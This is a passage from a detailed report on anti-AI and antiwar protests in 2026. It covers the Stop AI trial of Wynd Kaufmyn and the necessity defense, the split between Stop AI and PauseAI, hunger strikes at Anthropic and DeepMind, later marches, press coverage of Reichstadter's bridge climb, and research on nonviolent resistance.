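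Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21 Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to issue another when her trial began, but none of the coverage mentions Altman testifying.

Altman's testimony would have had limited legal value. He could have confirmed that he takes the danger seriously, which would have helped show that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable, but not that locking an office door could reduce the danger.

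### Kaufmyn's trial and sentence

Kaufmyn went on trial alone on June 1, 2026, the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco. The court had given her only a few days' notice. About 20 supporters and only one news outlet, the local site Gazetteer SF, attended a press conference beforehand, according to the site's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The reports do not explain why the court did not try Reichstadter with her, but a likely reason is that he had missed a hearing four weeks earlier.

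The jury convicted her on four misdemeanor counts, which the San Francisco District Attorney announced on June 9:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

The term "riot" comes from the statute and does not mean that anyone was violent. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end." Neither her office's account of the evidence nor the news coverage describes anyone being hurt or threatened.

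Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. On June 22 she announced that her sentence was 14 days. She would serve seven, starting on August 14, because each day in jail counts as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026).

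Mishaan also said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues." Three of the four convictions remained, and Kaufmyn still went to jail.

Reichstadter's position in San Francisco looks worse than hers. He put the chain on the door in front of a reporter, and prosecutors can also cite his alleged violation of the stay-away order and his missed hearing. If a jury convicts him on similar counts, he could reasonably expect a sentence longer than 14 days.

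Another San Francisco case suggests that even a large traffic blockade does not always bring a long sentence. Seven pro-Palestinian protesters blocked the Golden Gate Bridge on April 15, 2024. In July 2026 a jury convicted them of misdemeanors that carried up to five years in jail. In August each received six months' probation and 30 days in jail, which they could cut in half, according to *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years* (David, 2026). Prosecutors also dropped the felony conspiracy charges on which the jury had deadlocked. The case does not bind Washington's courts, and the Golden Gate protesters meant to stop traffic, whereas the disruption in Reichstadter's case was a side effect. Still, their sentences make it unlikely that he would get close to the maximum.

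### The necessity defense

Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity, the claim that she broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Reichstadter had made the same claim at the OpenAI blockade just before he locked the door, saying, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action."

California's standard jury instruction lists six things a defendant must prove, each as more likely than not:

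1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

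Kaufmyn had little trouble meeting some of these requirements. She had not created the danger, a chained door at a closed office put almost nobody at risk, and her willingness to go to jail was good evidence that she was sincere.

The emergency was harder to prove. Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years," but courts usually look for a threat that leaves no time for a lawful response. Her supporters could reply that it may become too late to prevent the catastrophe well before it happens, but she would still have to show why that required action on that particular Saturday.

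It was even harder to show that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative. She could vote, lobby, sue and demonstrate, and police had offered her a place to continue the protest a few feet away. She could argue that years of lawful warnings had failed, but judges tend to ask whether a lawful option existed, not whether it had worked. It was also unclear how a locked door could prevent extinction, since OpenAI's computers would keep running and the employees were at home.

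How Begert ruled on the necessity defense is not known. On June 1 Kaufmyn was still talking about what would happen "if we get the necessity defense," and neither Gazetteer SF nor the District Attorney's office reported the decision. The best clue is the testimony of Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who appeared as an expert witness. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her because of his testimony, which suggests that the jury heard it. If Begert had excluded every argument about the danger from AI, there would have been little reason to let Russell testify.

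But the judge may have allowed Russell's testimony for a narrower purpose. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that the court rejected an activist's necessity defense but held that he could use his mistaken belief in it to fight two charges. Kaufmyn also faced one of them, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. That crime requires a specific intent, which someone who honestly thinks the law allows the protest may lack. The activist had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was legal. Russell's testimony could have helped show that Kaufmyn's belief was also sincere, although an AI expert cannot say much about what the law allows.

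Either way, the jury convicted her on all four counts. If Begert did let the jurors consider necessity, they rejected it, but they could have accepted everything Russell said about the dangers of AI and still decided that she should have moved to the sidewalk.

### How it would fare on a bridge

Courts in Washington apply a similar test, which requires an imminent harm, no legal alternative and a direct connection between the crime and preventing the harm. Nothing in the coverage indicates that Reichstadter has tried the defense there, and he would probably do worse with it than Kaufmyn did.

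Reichstadter's argument about imminence is stronger for the war than for AI, because fighting could resume at any time despite the ceasefire. A judge might still object that there was no particular imminent attack Reichstadter could have prevented.

Reichstadter could also argue that his protest created much less danger than a war or a runaway AI. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors would point to the risk of a fall and to the police and rescue crews he kept busy for days, but that risk and disruption were small compared with the harms he was protesting.

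He would find it very hard to show that he had no legal alternative. The Sanders panel he had just attended was a lawful way to warn about AI. He could also have lobbied Congress or joined one of that day's May Day demonstrations. His reply, that an emergency required more than talks, is a political argument that a court would probably not accept.

The connection between the crime and preventing the harm is the weakest part. At OpenAI he had at least blocked the company he considered dangerous, but climbing the arch did not directly obstruct the war or AI development. The climb could help only by persuading many other people to act, and he acknowledged that one man on a bridge was "relatively powerless." Prosecutors could quote this to argue that even he did not believe the climb would prevent the harm.

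In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law they are not protesting. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that such protests cannot stop a government policy by themselves, and that petitioning Congress is always a lawful alternative. The decision does not bind courts in Washington, but a prosecutor could use the same reasoning against Reichstadter, who was not protesting the law against climbing bridges.

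He might still want to raise the defense for publicity, as the OpenAI defendants did. That would be harder in Washington, where a judge may hear the case without a jury and can exclude testimony about the war or AI.

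## Protests against AI companies before and after the bridge

Reichstadter's willingness to break the law is also the reason Stop AI exists. He and Sam Kirchner had been involved in PauseAI, an international protest group that requires members to obey the law. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American branch, said "I kicked them out," according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

### How Stop AI began

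Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary pause in the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and it has since grown into a network of local chapters.

Kirchner was organizing protests under the name "No AGI," and in February 2024 he and PauseAI US held one outside OpenAI. They then fell out over tactics. In a statement reprinted with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US says its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. The two men founded Stop AI later that year. A July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) also names Derek Allen as a co-founder, though most news accounts leave him out.

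Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a critical article, cites a report that the group had four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. The group had little money and no formal nonprofit behind it.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an early post, said most Americans were unlikely to feel strongly yet about stopping advanced AI, even though 63% had told pollsters that regulators should prevent superintelligence. Stop AI meant its blockades to show people who were already worried that they could act too.

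### What the group wants

Stop AI asks for much more in its written proposal than Reichstadter did from the arch. The proposal seems to date from around the start of 2025, when he was still one of the group's leaders. In it, the group calls on governments to shut down and destroy every general-purpose AI model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That would cover practically every chatbot people use today. The proposal would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and create a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

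To enforce the ban, governments would first outlaw any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what GPT-4 required. They would later lower the limit to 10¹², which the group says would still allow some specialized tools. This second number looks like a mistake. The group compares it with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's power is measured in calculations per second, while a training limit counts total calculations. An ordinary laptop can do a trillion calculations in about a second, so the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including most of the tools the group says it would allow.

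Stop AI has two strategies. One is to get 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, to join peaceful protests. Stop AI takes that threshold from research on campaigns to overthrow governments. The other is for a small group to repeatedly barricade the entrances of AI companies and data centers, which could "very easily" stop AGI, according to the proposal. The blockades of OpenAI were a small test of this strategy.

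The proposal's rule on violence is short: "We will never turn violent." It promises to condemn anyone who does.

The group was nonviolent but confrontational, even toward people who share its fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester jumping on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and calling the speaker, who chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer. Two months later, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has warned about AI.

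### Groups that stay within the law

In its code of conduct, PauseAI asks protesters to pledge nonviolence, comply with all applicable laws and cooperate with the police. PauseAI US also consults the authorities before a protest and turns away signs that could suggest violence, such as pictures of blood. It assigns one volunteer to make sure the protesters don't obstruct the sidewalk.

It also spends much of its time on ordinary politics. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a conference where members made signs, trained in lobbying, met with officials and held a protest. Elmore told Goldman that such work is "democratic change through democratic means."

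ControlAI, an advocacy group whose staff have criticized OpenAI and called for a ban on superintelligence, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians rather than holding demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

The groups also disagree about how long a halt should last. PauseAI wants a pause that could end once researchers know how to build advanced AI safely. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it thinks nobody could ever prove that advanced AI would stay safe.

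### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco, where he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard. For 30 days he consumed only water, vitamins and electrolytes.

On the first day he gave a lobby security guard a letter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard reports that he had three demands for the company:

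- stop endangering lives by developing AI;
- use its resources to help end the global AI race through international negotiations;
- have Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. He said he was acting in support of Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This was a smaller request than Reichstadter's first demand, because Hassabis could have said it without halting any work, while Amodei would have had to give up Anthropic's main business.

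Denys Sheremet fasted alongside Trazzi and does not seem to have made a separate demand. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet was still fasting that weekend, when he and Reichstadter talked by video, but it is unclear when he stopped. Reichstadter gave him advice on nutrition and told him the story of Sodom, in which God promises Abraham not to destroy the city if even ten good inhabitants can be found there. He wanted to see whether Anthropic had that many "people of integrity."

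Anthropic had not publicly responded by mid-month, and Morgan writes that neither company responded to the strikes. Reichstadter had said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, but he ended the strike after 30 days, apparently without a meeting.

Early in 2026, Hassabis expressed conditional support for a pause. This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, although Hassabis's support also depended on other countries joining. There is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

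### Splits inside Stop AI

Accounts differ on how Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025. Morgan, who interviewed him, writes that he left "amid internal disputes." Stop AI said in April 2026 that he and Kirchner had both been removed in 2025. Both accounts could describe the same dispute, but neither Morgan nor Stop AI says what it was about.

The group then elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to talk less about extinction. "I just think when people get too scared they just kind of shut down," he told a student newspaper. The change apparently frustrated Kirchner. In November he stormed out of a planning meeting, came back to ask for the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him in the head several times, according to Morgan. Hall said Kirchner had told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me."

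Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. On the morning of November 21, the day he was due in court over the OpenAI blockades, members found his home unlocked and empty. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to "murder people" at the company's offices, but Stop AI said it did not know of any specific threat.

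Transformer's guide says that Kirchner assaulted a member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI's own statement says only that he wanted access to funds and that his victim feared he might get a weapon. Friends said Kirchner had been under great strain and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. He was still missing in April 2026.

Stop AI spent the following months rebuilding. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion mentored it, and it began to talk more about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons. By April it had five co-leaders.

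On April 10, three weeks before Reichstadter climbed the bridge, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old man accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum over two years. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting there after being told that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

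Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. Kirchner's case gives her argument some support, because people who knew him also worried about the effect of such talk. An adviser to Stop AI publicly urged activists to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

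Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping peaceful groups together with violent ones. He thinks ignoring their concerns is also a risk. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, said the attack made nonviolent organizing more important because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do."

### Marches and arrests after the bridge

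Some larger protests against AI companies had begun before Reichstadter's bridge protest in May. In February, activists in Britain announced a "March Against the Machines" to OpenAI's London offices, and in March Stop AI joined a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco. There is no evidence that the bridge protest caused the ones that followed it.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | People | Main demand |
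|---|---|---|---|
| July 11 | March past AI companies in San Francisco | Hundreds | Company heads commit to a conditional pause |
| August 10 | Occupation at OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30 | Politicians "Dump Big Tech" |
| September 17 | Rally outside a San Francisco technology conference | About two dozen | Stop the AI race |
| October 20 | "Freeze AI Now" walkout in 50 cities | About two dozen in San Francisco | A pause while Congress sets rules |
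| November 19 | Rally and blockade at Anthropic | More than 100 | A ban on AI that improves itself |
| From November 23 | Elliot Callender's hunger strike at Anthropic | One, joined at times by others | Any one of eight conditions |

*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the July march went from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The marchers asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing the development of its most advanced models if every other major company credibly did so, which is almost exactly what Trazzi had asked of Hassabis. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he joined because the demand was so elegant, and that he would have stayed home if the message had only been that AI is bad. A narrow demand can bring in people who would not support a permanent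 ban. It may also explain why an orange "PAUSE AI" banner hung at the same march as signs with harsher messages.

In August the protests returned to Washington, where more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's office and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future." After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, as they had Reichstadter in May. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the climate group Sunrise Movement and an anti-AI group called QuitGPT organized the occupation as part of a campaign in more than 20 states.

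The students' message was mainly for politicians, though they were in a company's building. Some held signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator." One organizer spoke about jobs, clean drinking water and money in elections, and did not mention extinction in the remarks Wilkins quotes.

The same month, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for her part in the OpenAI blockade and urged technology executives to "regain your humanity," according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

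Reichstadter held another hunger strike in September, this time at San Francisco City Hall. It is unclear how long it lasted or how it ended.

### From companies to Congress

Turnout did not grow steadily. Only about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally on September 17, the last day of Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's large annual conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A similar number came to the "Freeze AI Now" protest at OpenAI's office a month later.

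The October event was much broader. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. It gives no total turnout, but if the other rallies were about as big as San Francisco's, well over a thousand people took part. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions. The founders had long experience of campaigning, and their goal differed from that of the 2025 hunger strikers. They wanted Congress to pass laws, and a pause in AI development to give it time to do so.

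The new groups aimed their protests directly at lawmakers. This was a change for the movement, but less so for Stop AI or Reichstadter. Stop AI's written demands had always been for governments, and it blocked companies' doors partly to get the public's attention. Reichstadter had also addressed governments from the bridge. The new groups also raised everyday complaints that more people share. In October, protesters carried signs about unelected technology companies and the water that data centers use.

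At another San Francisco march, in mid-November, protesters called on the US and China to end what its organizers saw as an AI Cold War and sign a treaty (Middlebrook (2026), in *Protest calls for AI treaty*).

### The day Anthropic went public

Protesters returned to Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people came. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives," according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). David Krueger, who spoke on the Sanders panel in April, addressed the crowd.

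By the afternoon most people had left, but some of those who stayed blocked the front doors. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) quotes a police lieutenant who said each would be released with a ticket and a court date, so Reichstadter faced a new case in San Francisco. Stop AI demonstrators kept pacing around the building with signs after the arrests. Reichstadter's presence at the same protest does not show that he had rejoined the group.

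The protesters outside the company wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, a much narrower demand than Reichstadter's ban on AGI and superintelligence. Their demand was close to the "skinny bill" that Representative Casar proposed the same month. Anthropic has written that such self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." In its stock offering paperwork, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

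In New York, police arrested at least four other people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Their concerns were mostly financial. The group Stop Funding Billionaires feared that pension funds would buy the shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses if AI stocks crashed. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters were also angry about Anthropic's part in military technology and domestic surveillance, and cites the US military's use of Claude in the war on Iran. The surveillance complaint is awkward, because Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over that use. But the protest did link the Iran war and AI development, the two causes of Reichstadter's bridge protest.

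### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

On November 23, four days after the arrests, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He held a sign telling Anthropic to stop doing a "really stupid idea," a play on RSI, the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.

Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end his hunger strike if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One, reported by Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, was that Anthropic stop developing AI and put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty." He also wanted the company to warn its users, about 250 million people, that AI might threaten humanity's existence, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики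 ШІ* (2026), a secondhand account in Ukrainian. A warning would cost little by comparison, and Anthropic could issue one without waiting for its competitors.

Only one of Reichstadter's 2025 demands, the meeting with Amodei, was this easy to grant. Callender gave Anthropic a better chance to end the strike by offering eight ways to do it, but this also made it harder for him to say that the company had no choice but to refuse.

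InternetUA reports that he mentioned earlier appeals to Californians to contact the governor's office about special legislative sessions on self-improving AI. He said that he had spoken to several Anthropic employees and that they were sympathetic. A supporter, Skye Parker, planned to fast with him for four days, and several people joined him in skipping Thanksgiving dinner.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender suggested he might continue for more than 40 days, which he said would be "bad press for Anthropic," and then take his demands to OpenAI. On the morning of December 2, Callender's tenth day on strike, Pho (2026) wrote in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* of a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The same gap had divided Reichstadter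 and Kirchner from PauseAI in 2024.

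## Who noticed the protest and whether such protests work

Reichstadter drew a lot of attention for someone protesting alone with a phone. Washington's radio and television stations covered the protest from Friday to Wednesday. NBC News, Fox News and the Associated Press reported it nationally, and Al Jazeera interviewed him for viewers abroad. Whether the coverage helped either of his causes depends partly on whether people learned what they were.

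### What the headlines mentioned

A count of 16 headlines about the 2026 protest, from 10 outlets, suggests that many people who only skimmed the news did not. The headlines turned up in searches, with no more than three from any outlet, so they are not a random sample.

Some headlines were easy to classify. NBC News's, as listed by the news aggregator Modern Action, was "Man climbs D.C. bridge to protest Iran war." Fox 5 DC's *Protester remains on Frederick Douglass Bridge Tuesday as delays continue* and WBOC's *DC Bridge Protest Ends* (2026) mention neither the war nor AI. "Anti-war" counts as a mention of the war, but "peace activist," which appears in the full headline of Common Dreams' *'The World Is Proud of You, Guido'* (2026), does not.

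| Causes in the headline | Number | Outlets |
|---|---|---|
| The war only | 4 | NBC News, Common Dreams, TRT World, Fox News |
| AI only | 0 | None |
| Both | 1 | Fox News |
| Neither | 11 | Fox 5 DC (3), WTOP (2), Washington Examiner (2), Common Dreams, Washingtonian, WBOC, 97.1 The River |

Five headlines mention the war and only one mentions AI. Even that one may not count, because Fox News also ran the same interview under a headline that teased the protester's "reason" without stating it. Seven of the 11 headlines that mention neither cause came from three Washington outlets, whose readers mostly needed to know whether they could drive across the bridge.

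This sample of headlines is too small to show what share of all the coverage mentioned AI, and the articles usually explained more than their headlines did. Newsday (2026) and other outlets carried an Associated Press report whose first sentence described him as "ending his stand against AI and the war in Iran." WBOC repeated that description under its four-word headline. But some articles left out AI too. Capital News Service (2026), a student news service in Maryland, introduced him only as "a man protesting the Iran war."

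### Admirers and critics

On Monday, CodePink supporters stood below the arch of the bridge. Medea Benjamin called the climb "a beautiful act of profound civil disobedience" that was "making waves all over the world," according to Common Dreams (2026). She told Reichstadter that he represented the majority of Americans. She was right about the war, which more than 60% of respondents called a mistake in a Washington Post/ABC News/Ipsos poll released on the day he went up. The poll did not measure whether they approved of his climbing a bridge to protest it.

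Explosive Media, a group known for viral videos mocking the Trump administration's war, released a short Lego-style animation on Saturday that portrayed Reichstadter as a hero. "Your dignity stands taller than the place you stood," the group wrote. Common Dreams describes Explosive Media as independent, though it calls the video Iranian in its headline.

In another post, the group told Reichstadter that "side by side, we will celebrate peace and victory together." An American protester might not welcome the word "victory" from a group on the other side of the war. The post made it easy for opponents to portray him as helping the enemy, even though he had condemned Iran's government to Fox News that same day. None of the coverage suggests he was involved in the film.

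Reichstadter became known online as "Bridge Guy," and Washingtonian called him one of the city's "most surreal viral figures in recent memory." The journalist Ford Fischer, who usually films large, noisy demonstrations, made an episode of his series *Activism, Uncensored* about him. Greg Collard, the managing editor of Racket News, introduced the episode by describing a one-man protest with a 168-foot view. One reader commented that this was a kind of protest he could support, "since he's mostly only inconveniencing himself." Another joked that Reichstadter would never get a foundation grant unless he added climate change and transgender rights to his list.

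Fox News called the protest a "6-day stunt" in its headline about the arrest. Reichstadter told Washingtonian that he had wanted to draw attention to the war and to AI, so he would presumably accept part of that description, but he rejected the implication that attention was the whole point. Complaints about traffic appear in the 2026 coverage mainly as reports of delays.

### Power and duty

Reichstadter summed up his thinking in a post from the arch on the first day, according to The Washington Times: "Revolutionary nonviolent non-cooperation with evil is our right, power & responsibility." By calling non-cooperation both a power and a responsibility, he claimed that it can achieve something and that people ought to do it whether or not it works.

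Reichstadter's claims about power are fairly consistent. He admitted that one man on a bridge is "relatively powerless," but he told Washingtonian that the war continued only through "passive acceptance" by everyone who sat and watched. In his view, the government could not continue the war if enough people stopped cooperating, and he meant the climb to give them the courage to do so. When supporters wrote that he had encouraged them, he said, "That's the point," and added that the next step was "organizing actual mass action."

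The idea that governments depend on obedience is old, but the political scientist Gene Sharp gave it its best-known modern form in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have little power of their own and rely on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers to carry out their wishes, so each of these groups can weaken a ruler by refusing.

Some policies need much less cooperation than others. The US has fought the Iran war with missiles, aircraft and volunteer troops, and employers withhold income tax from most people's pay, so an ordinary American who wants to stop contributing to the war has few obvious ways to do it. A strike by dockworkers or aircraft mechanics would matter more than a much larger crowd of sympathizers.

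AI development depends on even fewer people, since a few thousand researchers and engineers do most of the specialized work at the leading companies. If they refused to work en masse, development could slow quickly. But they are well paid, many believe in their work, and a company could hire replacements or use its own AI to do more of the work. Reichstadter appealed from the bridge to the whole public, most of whom work for neither the war effort nor the AI companies and so have no labor to withdraw.

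His claims about duty do not depend on whether the protest drew attention or worked. He said he refused to be complicit and had meant to fulfill his "duty to the truth." At the end of his 2025 hunger strike, which had won no concession, he wrote that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by," according to UnHerd (2026). If doing the right thing counts as success, he succeeded by climbing the bridge and making his appeal, even if nobody followed him.

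No study can refute that, but it is still open to argument. By his own account, he withdrew his labor from a war when he refused to train or deploy in 2003, whereas climbing an arch withdrew nothing that the government needed. Drivers and rescue crews also bore part of the burden without agreeing to it. A person who thinks children's lives are at stake presumably has a duty to protect them as well as to speak out, so it is important to choose a method that works.

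### What mass campaigns have achieved

The best-known evidence for the power of non-cooperation comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each involved at least 1,000 people and tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

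Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people. Almost anyone can join a strike or a boycott, including people unwilling to use violence, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. Police and soldiers are also more likely to have friends and relatives in a large, varied movement, which may make them hesitate to attack it.

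Chenoweth later observed that no campaign in the data had failed after drawing at least 3.5% of the population at its peak. Stop AI adopted this "3.5% rule". In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, and warned against treating the figure as a guarantee. Most successful campaigns never reached it. Large numbers may also be partly a result of success, since people like to join a movement that seems to be winning.

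Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, and that violent campaigns had done even worse.

These findings support Reichstadter's belief in mass non-cooperation, at least for removing a government. His hope of driving the Trump administration from power resembles the goals that Chenoweth and Stephan studied, although most of their cases involved dictators or foreign occupiers, whom people could not vote out. The success rates do not apply to ending a war overseas or banning a technology, which are different goals.

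The research also doesn't show whether one person can start such a campaign. Chenoweth and Stephan counted only movements that had already attracted 1,000 people, so their data would not include Reichstadter's climb. Many lone protesters have presumably inspired nobody, and no one keeps a list of them, so famous individuals whose defiance did spread, such as Rosa Parks, are a misleading guide. Parks also had an organized local movement behind her that was ready to call a bus boycott within days.

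### Why no mass antiwar movement formed

Reichstadter had no antiwar movement behind him. Most Americans disliked the Iran war, but relatively few did anything about it. In October, more than seven months after the bombing began, Berrigan (2026) was still asking where the movement had gone, in *Where Are the Iran War Protests?*

According to Al Jazeera's *Why are anti-war protests in the West muted on Iran?* (2026), the monitoring group Armed Conflict Location and Event Data counted about 3,200 demonstrations worldwide in the first month of the Iran war. Its equivalent figures were 3,700 for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and up to 6,100 for Israel's war on Gaza. Each event counts once, whether it is a march of 100,000 or a vigil of 20, and the figures do not show how many took place in the United States.

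Some American protests were small but serious. On April 20, eleven days before Reichstadter's climb, Capitol Police detained veterans, military family members and supporters after a demonstration on Capitol Hill. Robert Cheng, an Army veteran who took part, told Kim he felt a "deep sense of frustration" that Americans were letting another war begin.

The "No Kings" rallies against Trump in June and October 2025 drew between 4 and 6 million people, according to Heer's *The Politicians Won't Stop This War. Only the People Can* (2026). That is between 1% and 2% of the population, or up to half of the 3.5% threshold, though only for a day. Heer wanted the movement to become an antiwar movement at its next rally, on March 28.

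Just before that rally, Mondoweiss' *'No Kings' protest refusal to address the war on Iran* (2026) complained that opposing the war did not seem to be on the organizers' agenda. An organizer writing in The Nation (2026) had been more hopeful, expecting the war to be a major focus at the rally and on May 1. The organizer said the response had been weak until then because Trump was doing so many things activists opposed that they had no time left. The organizer was volunteering about 10 hours a day on a campaign against immigration enforcement and had "not had a single extra hour" for anything else.

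Waging Nonviolence (2026) blamed the way the war began. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration spent months arguing its case in public, which gave organizers time to prepare and something to organize around. The attack on Iran came without such a buildup. Since returning to office, Trump had already ordered strikes on six other countries without serious domestic opposition, and the strikes on Nigeria had drawn no protests at all.

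The article also argues that appeals to justice and international law rarely bring out large crowds while a war seems far away. Opposition tends to grow when people feel its effects through conscription, prices or cuts to public spending. This is a problem for Reichstadter's approach, because he appealed almost entirely to conscience.

The American Conservative's *Where's the Antiwar Left?* attributed the scarcity of street protests to demographics and technology. It noted that right-leaning podcasters seemed to be doing more to oppose the war than the traditionally dovish left. If so, some opposition had moved to places where a count of marches would miss it. On the left, when older activists complain to Berrigan that they see no outrage, she replies that they may be looking in the wrong place.

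The suddenness of the attack can help explain why few people protested in March, but it explains October poorly. Exhaustion and the war's distance from daily life fit the whole period better. Those explanations are also more discouraging for Reichstadter, since people with little free time and no personal stake in the war are unlikely to go on strike in response to his protest.

Brookings notes that an observer might have expected millions of peace protesters, given public opinion. Even that would not have guaranteed success, since millions of people around the world marched in February 2003 and the invasion of Iraq still went ahead the next month. Engler (2026), in *25 years after 9/11, how do we build a movement*, credits that movement with turning the tide against the war, but this took years. Reichstadter could fairly say that the marchers of 2003 went home afterward, which is why he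 wants strikes and occupations instead.

In May, a week after Reichstadter came down from the bridge, two founders of United for Peace & Justice, the largest coalition against the Iraq War, wrote in The Nation (2026) of the "compelling need" to build a movement against the Iran war, which was then ten weeks old. They thought the task was harder than it had been during the Iraq War because the government was more dangerous.

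### Whether disruption wins people over

Chenoweth and Stephan studied whole campaigns, while other researchers have tested how people react to a single disruptive act. The results of those tests seem at first to conflict.

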